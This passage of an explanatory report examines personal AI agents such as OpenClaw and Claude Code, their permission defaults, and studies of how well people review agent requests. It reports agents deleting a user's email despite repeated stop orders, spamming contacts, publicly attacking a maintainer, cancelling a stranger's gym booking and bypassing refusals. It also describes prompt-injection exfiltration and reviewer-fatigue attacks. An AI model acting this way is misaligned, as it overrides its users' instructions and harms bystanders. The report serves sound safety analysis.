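In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, a reporter describes the appeal first-hand. He forwarded some voice memos to his agent, which found transcription software, installed it and saved the transcripts to his desktop. He then told it to set up whatever it needed to call him and went back to writing. The phone rang as he was finishing the article. He could ignore the technical steps in both jobs, which he would otherwise have had to do or approve.

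Early reviewers of Operator had complained about having to supervise it. OpenClaw removed most of that supervision and was available in an app people already had open all day. Owners used it to clear their inboxes, manage calendars, reserve restaurant tables and check in for flights. The reporter's friend planned to give his agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit. Like the price floor in Kasbah, that limit is a standing permission that caps how much the owner can lose.

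By 30 January more than 114,000 people had starred the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and by mid-February 196,000 had. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) called the adoption incredible given how hard the software was to set up. He also called the project the most likely candidate for AI's equivalent of the Challenger disaster.

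GitHub stars are more like bookmarks than installations, and most GitHub users can program. The evidence that OpenClaw reached non-experts is weaker. Its website drew two million visitors in one week, and the company AI.com bought a Super Bowl advertisement and promised a version that required no technical skill. Willison thought that product was vaporware, since users could only reserve a username. Still, AI.com paid for the advertisement on the assumption that ordinary people wanted such an agent.

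### What it asked about and what it didn't

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the system for approving the agent's commands. The owner can block all commands, allow only those on a list, or allow everything. The owner can also have OpenClaw ask for approval of every command, only of commands missing from the list, or never. In spring 2026, the default was to allow everything and never ask, which the documentation called "YOLO mode" ("you only live once").

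The maintainers loosened OpenClaw's default for running commands during the months when the project was becoming famous. OpenClaw's *fix*, from the Clawdbot period, set the default to a list of allowed commands. By April, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* described running without approval as "now the default".

The table shows the defaults in May 2026, based on the security guidance that OpenClaw publishes for owners.

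| Situation | Default |
|---|---|
| A stranger sends the agent a direct message | The program ignores it until the owner approves a pairing code |
| The agent wants to run a command on the owner's computer | The command runs without a prompt |
| The agent could reach the rest of the computer | Isolation is off unless the owner sets it up |
| The agent reads a web page or email | The program marks the text as untrusted, and the model still reads it |
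| The agent tries to loosen its own approval settings | The program refuses |

The maintainers say the absence of prompts is intentional and isn't a vulnerability by itself, and they have a point. A single job can involve dozens of commands, and few people could judge a request to run `gog gmail search 'in:inbox' --max 20 -a`, a command one owner's agent used. Such prompts would probably cause approval fatigue without stopping much.

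But even the strictest setting leaves gaps for an ordinary user, because the approvals cover only commands. The agent uses other tools to send a message or click a payment button in a browser. The owner can take those tools away, but the command approvals won't make the agent ask before it uses them, even for a payment.

The pairing code controls who can give the agent orders, but it doesn't stop the agent from following instructions hidden in the material it reads. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes a security researcher who looks for three conditions together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. OpenClaw meets all three. So does any agent that reads a user's mail, opens a host's listing and writes to the host, as the weekend trip requires.

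### Unwanted messages and harmful skills

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, started using OpenClaw in late January. At first it sent him a news digest every morning at 5.30. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife, and others to random contacts. Boyd told Bloomberg that the software was dangerous and had come out far too early. He rewrote parts of it to make his own copy safer, but a non-expert could at best have switched it off.

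In another case, the person harmed had never installed the program. In February Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used charting library, rejected a code contribution from an account that appeared to be an OpenClaw agent. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison thought the agent could have done this unprompted, but noted that its owner could just as easily have told it to. The owner later contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Approval prompts protect people like Shambaugh only if the owner is paying attention and cares what happens to other people.

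Skills pose a different danger because the owner installs them herself. Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* lists malicious skills among the problems researchers found, along with badly configured installations and vulnerability to prompt injection. Someone who adds a skill for booking trains can't tell whether it also copies her passwords unless she can read its code. Even a well-meant skill expands what the agent can do when it follows a mistaken or planted instruction.

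From the end of March, according to the release notes of OpenClaw (2026), the program refused by default to install skills and plugins if an automatic scan found critical problems in them. By October, it had dropped this built-in blocking, as OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains. It now trusts the project's own catalogue, warns about other new sources, and lets owners write stricter rules.

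### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

As director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, Summer Yue worked on making AI systems do what people intend. She had tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks and, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, came to trust it with small tasks. In February 2026 she used it on her real inbox, asking it to suggest what to archive or delete and telling it not to act until she said so.

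The agent began deleting mail. Willison describes Yue's screenshots, which show her asking at 6.00 pm what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The agent carried on, and labelled one command a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of mail to keep. Yue ran to her Mac mini and shut down the processes by hand.

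*Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. The entry is an AI-generated summary and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. At least one of the agent's commands was meant to move mail to the trash, so some of the emails may have been recoverable.

Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long job fills that space, the software replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains. In Yue's case, the summary left out the instruction to wait.

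An example with made-up numbers shows why weeks of testing didn't reveal the fault. Suppose the model can hold 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and each email takes up 500. A test inbox of 50 emails needs only 25,000 tokens, so the whole conversation fits, the instruction stays in it, and the test can't show whether the instruction would survive being summarised. An inbox of 2,000 emails needs a million tokens, so the software has to summarise repeatedly. If each summary kept the instruction 95 per cent of the time, the instruction would survive ten summaries only about 60 per cent of the time.

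An instruction in the conversation is a weak safeguard even if it is never deleted, because the model may misinterpret it or follow a planted instruction instead. OpenClaw's own guidance calls such instructions "soft guidance only" and relies on controls outside the model for enforcement.

Yue could, for example, have given the agent permission to read her mail but not to delete it. The model would still have lost her instruction and might still have tried to empty the inbox, but the mail service would have rejected the attempt. However, the agent also couldn't have deleted anything after she agreed to its suggestions, so she would have had to delete the emails herself or grant the permission then.

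An outside limit also has to distinguish between actions such as searching and deleting. OpenClaw's list of allowed commands identifies programs only by name or location. If Yue had put her mail program on the list so that the agent could search without asking, the same entry would have let it delete mail. A non-expert would be unlikely to foresee that. It's unclear which default her machine used, because the maintainers loosened it sometime between January and April.

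Her attempts to stop the agent failed for a related reason, because she was only adding text to the conversation. Days later, OpenClaw (2026) extended the list of phrases that make the program itself end a run. The additions included "stop openclaw", with or without exclamation marks, and "do not do that", both close to what Yue had typed. The phrase has to be the whole message, so "stop, those are the wrong emails" would presumably not work. With a stop button, a panicking user would not have to guess the wording.

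Unlike the participants in the gauge experiments, Yue was paying attention. She noticed the problem within minutes and knew exactly what it was, but she couldn't stop it from her phone.

### Who was supposed to use it

Steinberger told Bloomberg that OpenClaw was unfinished and meant for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing" and who understand the risks of language models. OpenClaw's security guidance calls it both a product and an experiment, warns that no setup is perfectly secure, and advises owners to begin with the least access that works. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Goldman that average users might want to stay away.

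These warnings were honest, but they are hard to reconcile with the defaults. Steinberger said the main security breaches came from people who hadn't read the guidelines. People who don't read guidelines also don't change settings, so OpenClaw's defaults leave them with no confirmation prompts and no isolation. The advice to start small protects only those who already know how to restrict the program.

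Expertise didn't prevent these failures either. Boyd wrote software for a living and Yue worked on AI safety. Two cases can't show how often such failures happen, particularly as nobody has a reliable count of users and a Meta safety researcher's failure gets far more attention than an uneventful week. But they make it hard to argue that these accidents happen only to people who don't know what they are doing.

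### "Even my mum"

Steinberger announced on 14 February 2026, about a week before Yue's story spread, that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote that his next mission was to build "an agent that even my mum can use", which he said would need a much broader change, a lot more thought about how to do it safely, and access to the newest models and research. OpenClaw would move to an independent foundation with OpenAI's support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents" (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*).

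OpenAI could supply the models and research immediately, and both matter. OpenClaw's guidance recommends using the strongest available model because weaker ones are easier to manipulate. A better model might also have been less likely to delete hundreds of emails in response to a request for suggestions, but it would still have been able to delete them. Setting an agent's default permissions falls under the other two items on Steinberger's list, and nobody had finished that work.

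### OpenClaw in autumn 2026

The project is still active. A July release simplified the setup and improved the official apps for phones and Macs (OpenClaw, 2026). Large companies have taken up the idea too, including Meta, which says it modelled its Muse agent on OpenClaw.

OpenClaw agents still do things people don't expect. In August Willison quoted one that was using an Australian gym's booking site. It found that the site let anyone cancel other people's reservations, tested this on the first person on a waiting list, and reported that its owner had moved up from fourth place to third.

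The defaults have stayed permissive. In September, OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* still described a default setup with isolation off and commands running without prompts. By October the standard setting was called "Full Access". Under it, an agent can have permitted changes made to OpenClaw's own configuration without a person's approval, which agents on restricted settings need. Agents can also send messages across chat apps by default, so a request typed in one app can lead to a message in another. Existing owners who had never changed that setting received the new default when they upgraded.

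The October documentation also suggests a setup for a family agent, which runs in isolation and can read files but can't change them, run commands or use a browser. This setup would be much safer for Steinberger's mother, but the agent couldn't book a weekend away for her.

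## How well people review an agent's requests

Operator was supposed to stop before every purchase, while OpenClaw ran commands without asking. Which approach is safer depends partly on how often people would refuse a harmful action if asked to approve it. The older evidence concerns phone permissions and browser warnings. In 2026 several researchers studied the question with AI agents, on tasks including coding, email and travel.

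### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

The largest test appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that from August an automated reviewer would decide on most of the programming agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts.

In one study, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

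They refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Their miss rates were therefore about 86 and 11 per cent. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
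| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed. Asking them to check every command the reviewer approved would therefore have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers did worse in long sessions. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands that came early and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same people over time. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even fresh testers missed about 83 per cent.

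The 13.6 per cent figure may not apply to personal agents. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to justify a new default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad decision had no consequences for them. In the 2007 banking experiment, people using their own passwords were more careful. The announcement also doesn't give the number of harmless commands either side refused in the study, which matters because a reviewer that refused everything would catch every harmful command.

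Most importantly, the study used coding commands and included no consumers. A non-expert might judge a request to "pay this host €240" much better than a tester judges a line of code. In October, Anthropic nevertheless announced that it would make the automated reviewer the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans, while noting that these data cover only Claude Code.

### Why people approve almost everything

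People approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent if only three commands in 100 deserved refusal, and Anthropic thinks most prompts concern safe, routine commands. The controlled test is more informative because most testers approved when they should have refused.

Users are much more critical of plans that Claude presents for approval, rejecting 39 per cent of them. Some of the difference must come from the plans themselves, since users can dislike a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, and Anthropic didn't test whether people catch more harmful actions this way. But users are likely to have an opinion about what a plan contains. For the weekend trip, the agent could propose to book a flat near the station for two nights, pay a €240 deposit and tell the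 host about a late arrival. The user could object to any of that without technical knowledge.

Many Claude Code users had given broad standing permissions, even though they are presumably better than most people at judging what such permissions allow. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Five per cent allowed every command, and another 43 per cent had rules that allowed, for example, any Python program, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

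In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle requests, though only 107 answered the survey's questions about permissions. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

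In the same survey, 70 per cent of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 13.6 per cent, although the two studies involved different people. The survey's respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people's accounts of how they handle warnings have been unreliable before.

About three quarters of practitioners look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent look more closely at requests they didn't expect. This is sensible, but it fails when a harmful request looks routine, as in the invoice case, where the agent asked to send an ordinary-looking file to an approved recipient.

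Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a user's settled preference, because the user may have been tired or facing a deadline. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. A user who won't let her agent open a bank statement might object only to its opening that document, or she might not want it to look into her finances at all.

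In their survey, about 59 per cent of respondents said they would never let an agent see email or other personal information. They were thinking of coding assistants, which rarely need such information, but a personal agent can do very little without it.

### Horvitz's rule with an inattentive reviewer

In the earlier example of Horvitz's rule, the user was perfectly attentive, and asking her was better than either acting or doing nothing whenever the probability *p* that she wanted the action was between 0.2 and 0.99.

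Suppose instead that she catches 13.6 per cent of wrong actions, like Anthropic's testers, and approves every right one. The other illustrative values stay the same: a right action is worth +1, a wrong one −20, and a request costs 0.2. Then:

- doing nothing yields 0;
- acting yields 21*p* − 20;
- asking yields *p* − 20 × 0.864 × (1 − *p*) − 0.2, or 18.28*p* − 17.48.

Asking beats acting only when *p* is below about 0.926, and it beats doing nothing only when *p* is above about 0.956. No value of *p* meets both conditions, so asking is never the best choice. The agent should do nothing when *p* is below 0.952 and act without asking when it is above.

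This result depends heavily on the share of the job's value that a request uses up. If that share were less than about 0.13, asking would be the best choice for at least some values of *p*. On the weekend trip, a prompt that takes a minute on a job that saves 28 minutes uses up about 0.04 of the job's value. At that share, asking is worthwhile even with this poor reviewer when *p* is between about 0.947 and 0.985. If the share stays at 0.2, asking also becomes useful once she catches more than 21 per cent of wrong actions.

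Asking would still never be the best choice if a wrong payment did harm of 200 instead of 20. In that case, the agent should do nothing until *p* reached 0.995. A reviewer who approves most wrong payments offers little protection against a very harmful one, so below that threshold the agent does better not to pay.

Few people would want an agent that follows this rule. If it were 95 per cent sure its user wanted the deposit paid, it would neither pay nor ask, and she would probably lose the room. The calculation also treats each request separately, so it leaves out any effect one prompt has on her attention to the next.

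### People who don't write software

At least one study has tested this directly with non-programmers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed data from 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven actions were necessary for what the user had requested, and the other seven went beyond it. Every prompt described the action in plain language and gave the amount, data or recipient involved.

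One group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested actions and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones. Their approval rates varied a lot:

| Unrequested action | Share of the group that approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
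| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Yan counts all these approvals as failures, which is a bit harsh. A call to the airport does little harm, and someone might be glad of travel insurance once the agent suggests it. Excluding the phone call, the group approved 32 per cent of unrequested actions. A third of the group let the assistant permanently delete a file that nobody had told it to delete, which is harder to excuse.

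Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, and plain language may be part of the reason. But they answered only 18 prompts, spent about eight seconds on each, and should have refused more than a third of them. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command, in some cases after 50 or more ordinary prompts. Reviewing requests from a personal agent that works well will be more like the testers' task, with perhaps weeks of good requests between bad ones. Yan's participants also weren't risking their own money or privacy, which could have made them either more or less careful.

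A second group of 44 received only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed eight of the necessary actions. Seven of the ten were for unrequested actions, so the right answer to most prompts was no. Participants still approved 46 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40 per cent in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Fewer and more relevant prompts evidently didn't make them stricter, although fatigue had little time to build up in a study that took about 11 minutes.

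The last 35 participants first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when prompted, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, this group blocked only about 40 per cent of unrequested actions. Some people approved actions they had said beforehand an assistant should never take. This happened in 24 of the 56 cases where Yan could compare the two answers.

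Yan can't say why this group was more lenient, partly because its members saw prompts only in the categories they had marked "ask". Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling is poor evidence that a user is stopping the right requests.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied a larger mixed group of 303 people, 39 per cent of whom worked in technical jobs. The participants used agents the researchers had sabotaged. In one task, an AI travel agent inflated a transport price to push users towards a favoured company. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

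Only 8.6 per cent of people reported noticing anything unusual when the sole warning was a notice at the start, compared with 20 per cent when a reminder appeared beside every reply and 25 per cent when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious output. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for these three groups, so the differences are only a rough guide. Li and colleagues' figures can't be compared directly with Yan's because they measure noticing rather than approval. Domain experts did no better than general users.

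### What a better prompt can do

Hossain and colleagues, who described the invoice case, also tested whether a different display would help people catch such requests. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four displays. Each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke an instruction from the user.

The simplest display gave a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. If the trip agent had been tricked into collecting bank emails, this display might show that the attachment was made from those emails and that sending it would give them to the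 host.

| Display | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging it better is less certain. After adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on several linked steps, people did equally badly with both displays, making seven unsafe approvals out of 30 with each.

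Better displays also led people to refuse more legitimate requests, which could matter a lot outside the laboratory. If 100 of every 10,100 requests were forbidden, switching from the simplest display to the last one would lead people to stop about 31 more of them, but also to refuse about 580 more legitimate requests. That is about 19 legitimate requests refused for each additional forbidden one stopped, which could be acceptable for large payments but not for calendar entries. The last display also takes twice as long to read as the simplest, and people who rarely see a forbidden request may stop reading it.

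Horvitz's rule offers a way to compare these reviewers. The table uses the same illustrative values as before, including a cost of 0.2 for each request:

| Reviewer | Wrong actions caught | Right actions approved | Asking is best when *p* is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly attentive user | 100% | 100% | 0.20 and 0.99 |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined effect stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 0.88 and 0.98 |
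| Yan, every action reviewed | 59.6% | 94.1% | 0.92 and 0.98 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 0.94 and 0.97 |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 100% (assumed) | No value |

Even with the best of these real reviewers, the agent should ask only if it is at least about 88 per cent sure that the user wants the action. If it is less sure, asking can't make a risky action safe, because people approve too many of its wrong guesses. The exact thresholds depend on the values assigned to harm and interruption.

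The timing of a prompt may also matter. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that most current agents carry out the whole task and leave the user to inspect the result. The study's 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps. In the trip example, checking the dates before the agent starts comparing rooms can avoid a repeat of the whole search. But this preference doesn't establish that people catch more mistakes when they are prompted earlier.

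### A reviewer who tires

If each prompt makes the user less attentive to later ones, asking about everything could be less safe than asking about some things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple model. The chance *r* that a reviewer catches a dangerous action depends on *ℓ*, the number of requests she has had to review:

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

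*C* is the number of requests she can handle before she tires. She catches everything up to that point, and each further request lowers her catch rate by two percentage points until it reaches 20 per cent. If *C* is 25, she catches 80 per cent at 35 requests and 20 per cent at 65 or more.

An agent that asks for approval too rarely lets dangerous actions through unreviewed, but asking too often tires the reviewer before those actions come up. Turan simulated this with 125 coding actions, many deliberately difficult, and used a language model to score each one's risk. For *C* = 25, the best policy sent 64 per cent of the actions to the reviewer and let through 42 per cent of the dangerous ones, compared with 57 per cent when the reviewer had to check everything. Both figures are high because the model's risk scores were poor for these difficult cases.

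An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, when the agent asked about 88 per cent of routine actions, such an attack had a 40 per cent chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When it asked about only 26 per cent, the attack failed until there had been about 100 harmless actions. A dishonest booking site could try something similar by making the agent ask its user about dozens of trivial details before requesting her bank emails.

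Turan didn't fit the formula to data from real people, and the advantage of asking less often follows from the assumed decline in attention. Anthropic's results support that decline, but not the assumption that reviewers are perfect when fresh. Even when exhausted, Turan's reviewer catches 20 per cent, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught early in their sessions. Asking reviewers like Anthropic's testers less often would protect very little. It would be more worthwhile for Yan's participants, who blocked about 60 per cent of unrequested actions, if their attention also declined with use. Yan's sessions were too short to show whether it does.

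### Whether agents push people out of oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame much of this weakness on how companies build agents. Mitchell and Ghosh argued in 2025 that people should keep some control over agents. In the 2026 paper, they and Passi worry that people lose the ability to use the control they have.

According to Mitchell and colleagues, the user of an agent is trying to get something done while also supervising the system that does it. The agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than she can read them, and its interface reflects what it is doing more than what she needs to know. She starts approving requests by habit. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill and knowledge needed to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the more a system does,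 the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers train models on human feedback, so poor oversight could carry over into later systems.

There is good evidence that people often oversee agents badly. The claim that long use makes them worse at it has less direct support. It draws on research into other kinds of automation and on early studies of people writing with chatbots. Anthropic did measure a decline, but only within single sessions. The practitioners who said they had become less careful offer more direct evidence, but they may simply have learned which requests were safe.

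Losing skill probably matters less when booking a weekend away than when programming, since most people still know what they want from a holiday. Losing context could matter more. A user who had compared ten listings herself might notice that a €240 deposit was unusually high. If the agent did the comparing, she would get the prompt without having seen the alternatives.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers add friction at well-chosen points and build displays that help users catch up with what the agent has done. They also recommend that organisations train overseers and rotate them to protect their attention, but a household can't do much of this.

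Anthropic responded to the same problem by taking most decisions away from the user. This worked better in its test, but a dangerous command is often recognisable from its text, whereas whether a host may know about a friend's operation depends on what the user and her friend want. Yan's automated reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, and users approved nearly half of them.

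## Permission rules, isolation and reversible actions

An agent needs approval only for actions that could do harm. If the trip agent can't reach its user's bank account, she doesn't have to decide whether it may read her statements. If she can restore whatever it deletes, it can tidy her files before showing her the result. Either way, she has fewer decisions to get wrong. Standing rules could reduce the number further, as long as she writes sensible rules or software correctly predicts what she would have chosen.

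### Isolation

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, describes how the company limits what its agents can reach. Anthropic uses these limits because training and filters make bad behaviour rarer but don't eliminate it. On one test of prompt injection, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time, but attackers who could adapt and try 100 times succeeded in 5 to 6 per cent of cases. Limits outside the model still hold when an attack succeeds, and they also reduce the damage from the model's own mistakes.

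Claude Code originally asked before every file change, command and network connection. Anthropic then gave it a sandbox, which is a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces. Inside the sandbox, Claude can read files and change those in its working folder, but it has no network access by default. Most commands can do little harm under these restrictions, so Claude runs them without asking. This cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent, so a programmer who used to answer 50 would now answer eight. The reduction is useful because Anthropic's testers were refusing only about one dangerous command in 20 after 50 prompts. But it doesn't measure whether fewer harmful actions get through.

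Programmers can still approve exceptions to the sandbox. Anthropic decided this wouldn't work for Cowork, its desktop agent for office tasks, because a typical user can't judge a technical command. Cowork therefore runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. On the real computer, the virtual machine can access only Claude's own settings and a folder the user chooses. Cowork can open that folder as read-only, with read and write access, or with changes allowed but not deletions. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, which gets a temporary token with fewer permissions than the user's login.

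This protects the files on her laptop much better than it protects her accounts. Once she connects Cowork to her email, it can still send a message to the wrong person, even from a perfectly isolated machine. The nearest equivalent for an account is limited access granted by the service itself. Read-only permission would have protected Summer Yue's inbox, but a virtual machine on her Mac would not have.

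Isolation also causes practical problems. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. It later moved the part that handles conversation with the user outside and ran only code inside. Companies also complained that their security software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing inside the virtual machine.

### Leaks through permitted channels

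Anthropic describes one failure, reported by an outsider, in which a file in the user's Cowork folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork has to contact to work. Anthropic now also checks whose key each request uses.

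The filter had checked the destination but not what Claude was doing there. A filter that lets the trip agent contact a booking site has the same weakness, since it would let the agent send her bank emails through the site's message form just as it would a question about parking.

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested a different attack by sending a colleague a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of it was routine, but one step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter that compares the agent's actions with the user's request can't catch this, because the harmful step is part of the request. Anthropic concluded that only technical limits would have worked, either blocking the outgoing connection or preventing Claude from reading the credentials. Someone who copies a holiday-planning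 prompt from social media takes the same risk, and is less likely than a programmer to notice the extra step.

Three other reported flaws let a downloaded project run an attacker's code before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. In Anthropic's experience, the virtual machines and operating-system restrictions held up well, but the filter the company wrote failed. A product that advertises a virtual machine may therefore still have weaknesses in the newer software around it.

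### Keeping private data and strangers apart

The file upload depended on three conditions that OpenClaw also meets: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In 2025 Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta". Meta's "Rule of Two", from the same year, says an agent should have at most two of the three in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta's version of the third condition also covers actions that change something, such as making a payment.

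Taking one of the three away from the trip agent makes it safer but leaves more work for the user:

| What the agent lacks | What it can still do | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Search for rooms and write to hosts | Find the dates in her mail, type them in and pay |
| Text from strangers | Read messages from her friend and book a room she has chosen | Compare the listings and read the hosts' replies |
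| Outside contact | Read her mail and saved listings, and draft a message | Find the listings, send the message and pay |

Two of these rows are harder to achieve than they look. An inbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so an agent that can read all of it already meets two conditions. Browsing also counts as outside contact, because an agent can leak text by including it in a web address it requests.

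Splitting the job between two agents would preserve more usefulness. One could read the user's mail and pass on only two dates. The second, which never sees the mail, could search for rooms and write to hosts. An attacker who fooled the second agent would get the dates of a holiday and little else. The user would still have to approve the payment, or make it herself, because a saved card is also sensitive. The second agent also wouldn't see in her mail that her friend needs a ground-floor room, so somebody would have to decide whether to tell it.

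Splitting the work between two agents fails if the first passes on a free-text summary, which could contain bank details or a planted instruction. Anthropic warns that attackers can exploit a main agent that trusts its helpers' reports more than other text. It also warns that an instruction planted in an agent's long-term memory comes back every time the agent starts. Two agents that share a memory would therefore not be isolated from each other.

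Software can enforce such limits without a model's judgement. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems for user permissions. Three of them put security labels on data and tools, and stop data labelled "private" from reaching a tool labelled "public". Users can often label their own request, but usually not the outside data or the tools, so they have to accept someone else's judgement of what is private.

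Limits on combinations address leaks and attacks. They wouldn't have stopped Operator from buying the $31 eggs, since no stranger had tricked it.

### Rules that users write

A user could also settle matters in advance with rules such as "never read my bank statements". The rule-writers in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask" instead, which settled nothing. The actions in each category show why choosing anything else was difficult:

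| Category | Requested actions | Unrequested actions | Chose "ask", of 35 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $35 ride to the airport | $12 insurance, $25 lounge pass | 31 |
| Sending or publishing | Messages to a dinner host, a roommate and a colleague | Call to the airport, public post about the trip | 31 |
| Deleting | Promotional email, duplicate itinerary | Old work timesheet | 29 |
| Reading private information | None | Bank transactions, private messages | 23 |

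In the first three categories, neither "allow" nor "never" was right for every action. "Never spend" would have blocked the ride to the airport, while "allow" would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. A price limit wouldn't have helped either, because the ride cost more than both unrequested purchases. A rule about recipients would have worked better in the second category, where "message people I name, but nobody else" would probably have sorted all five actions correctly.

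In the last category, "never" would have been right every time, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. They didn't know which requests were coming, and a real user might well want her agent to search her messages for the dates of a trip.

Participants who did write "never" or "allow" rules had mixed results. The "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions but also 11 that the task needed, and the "allow" rules let 15 unrequested actions through. Writing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. Participants took 129 seconds with rules, including the time spent writing them, and 142 seconds without, a difference that could be due to chance. The time saved would presumably grow over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

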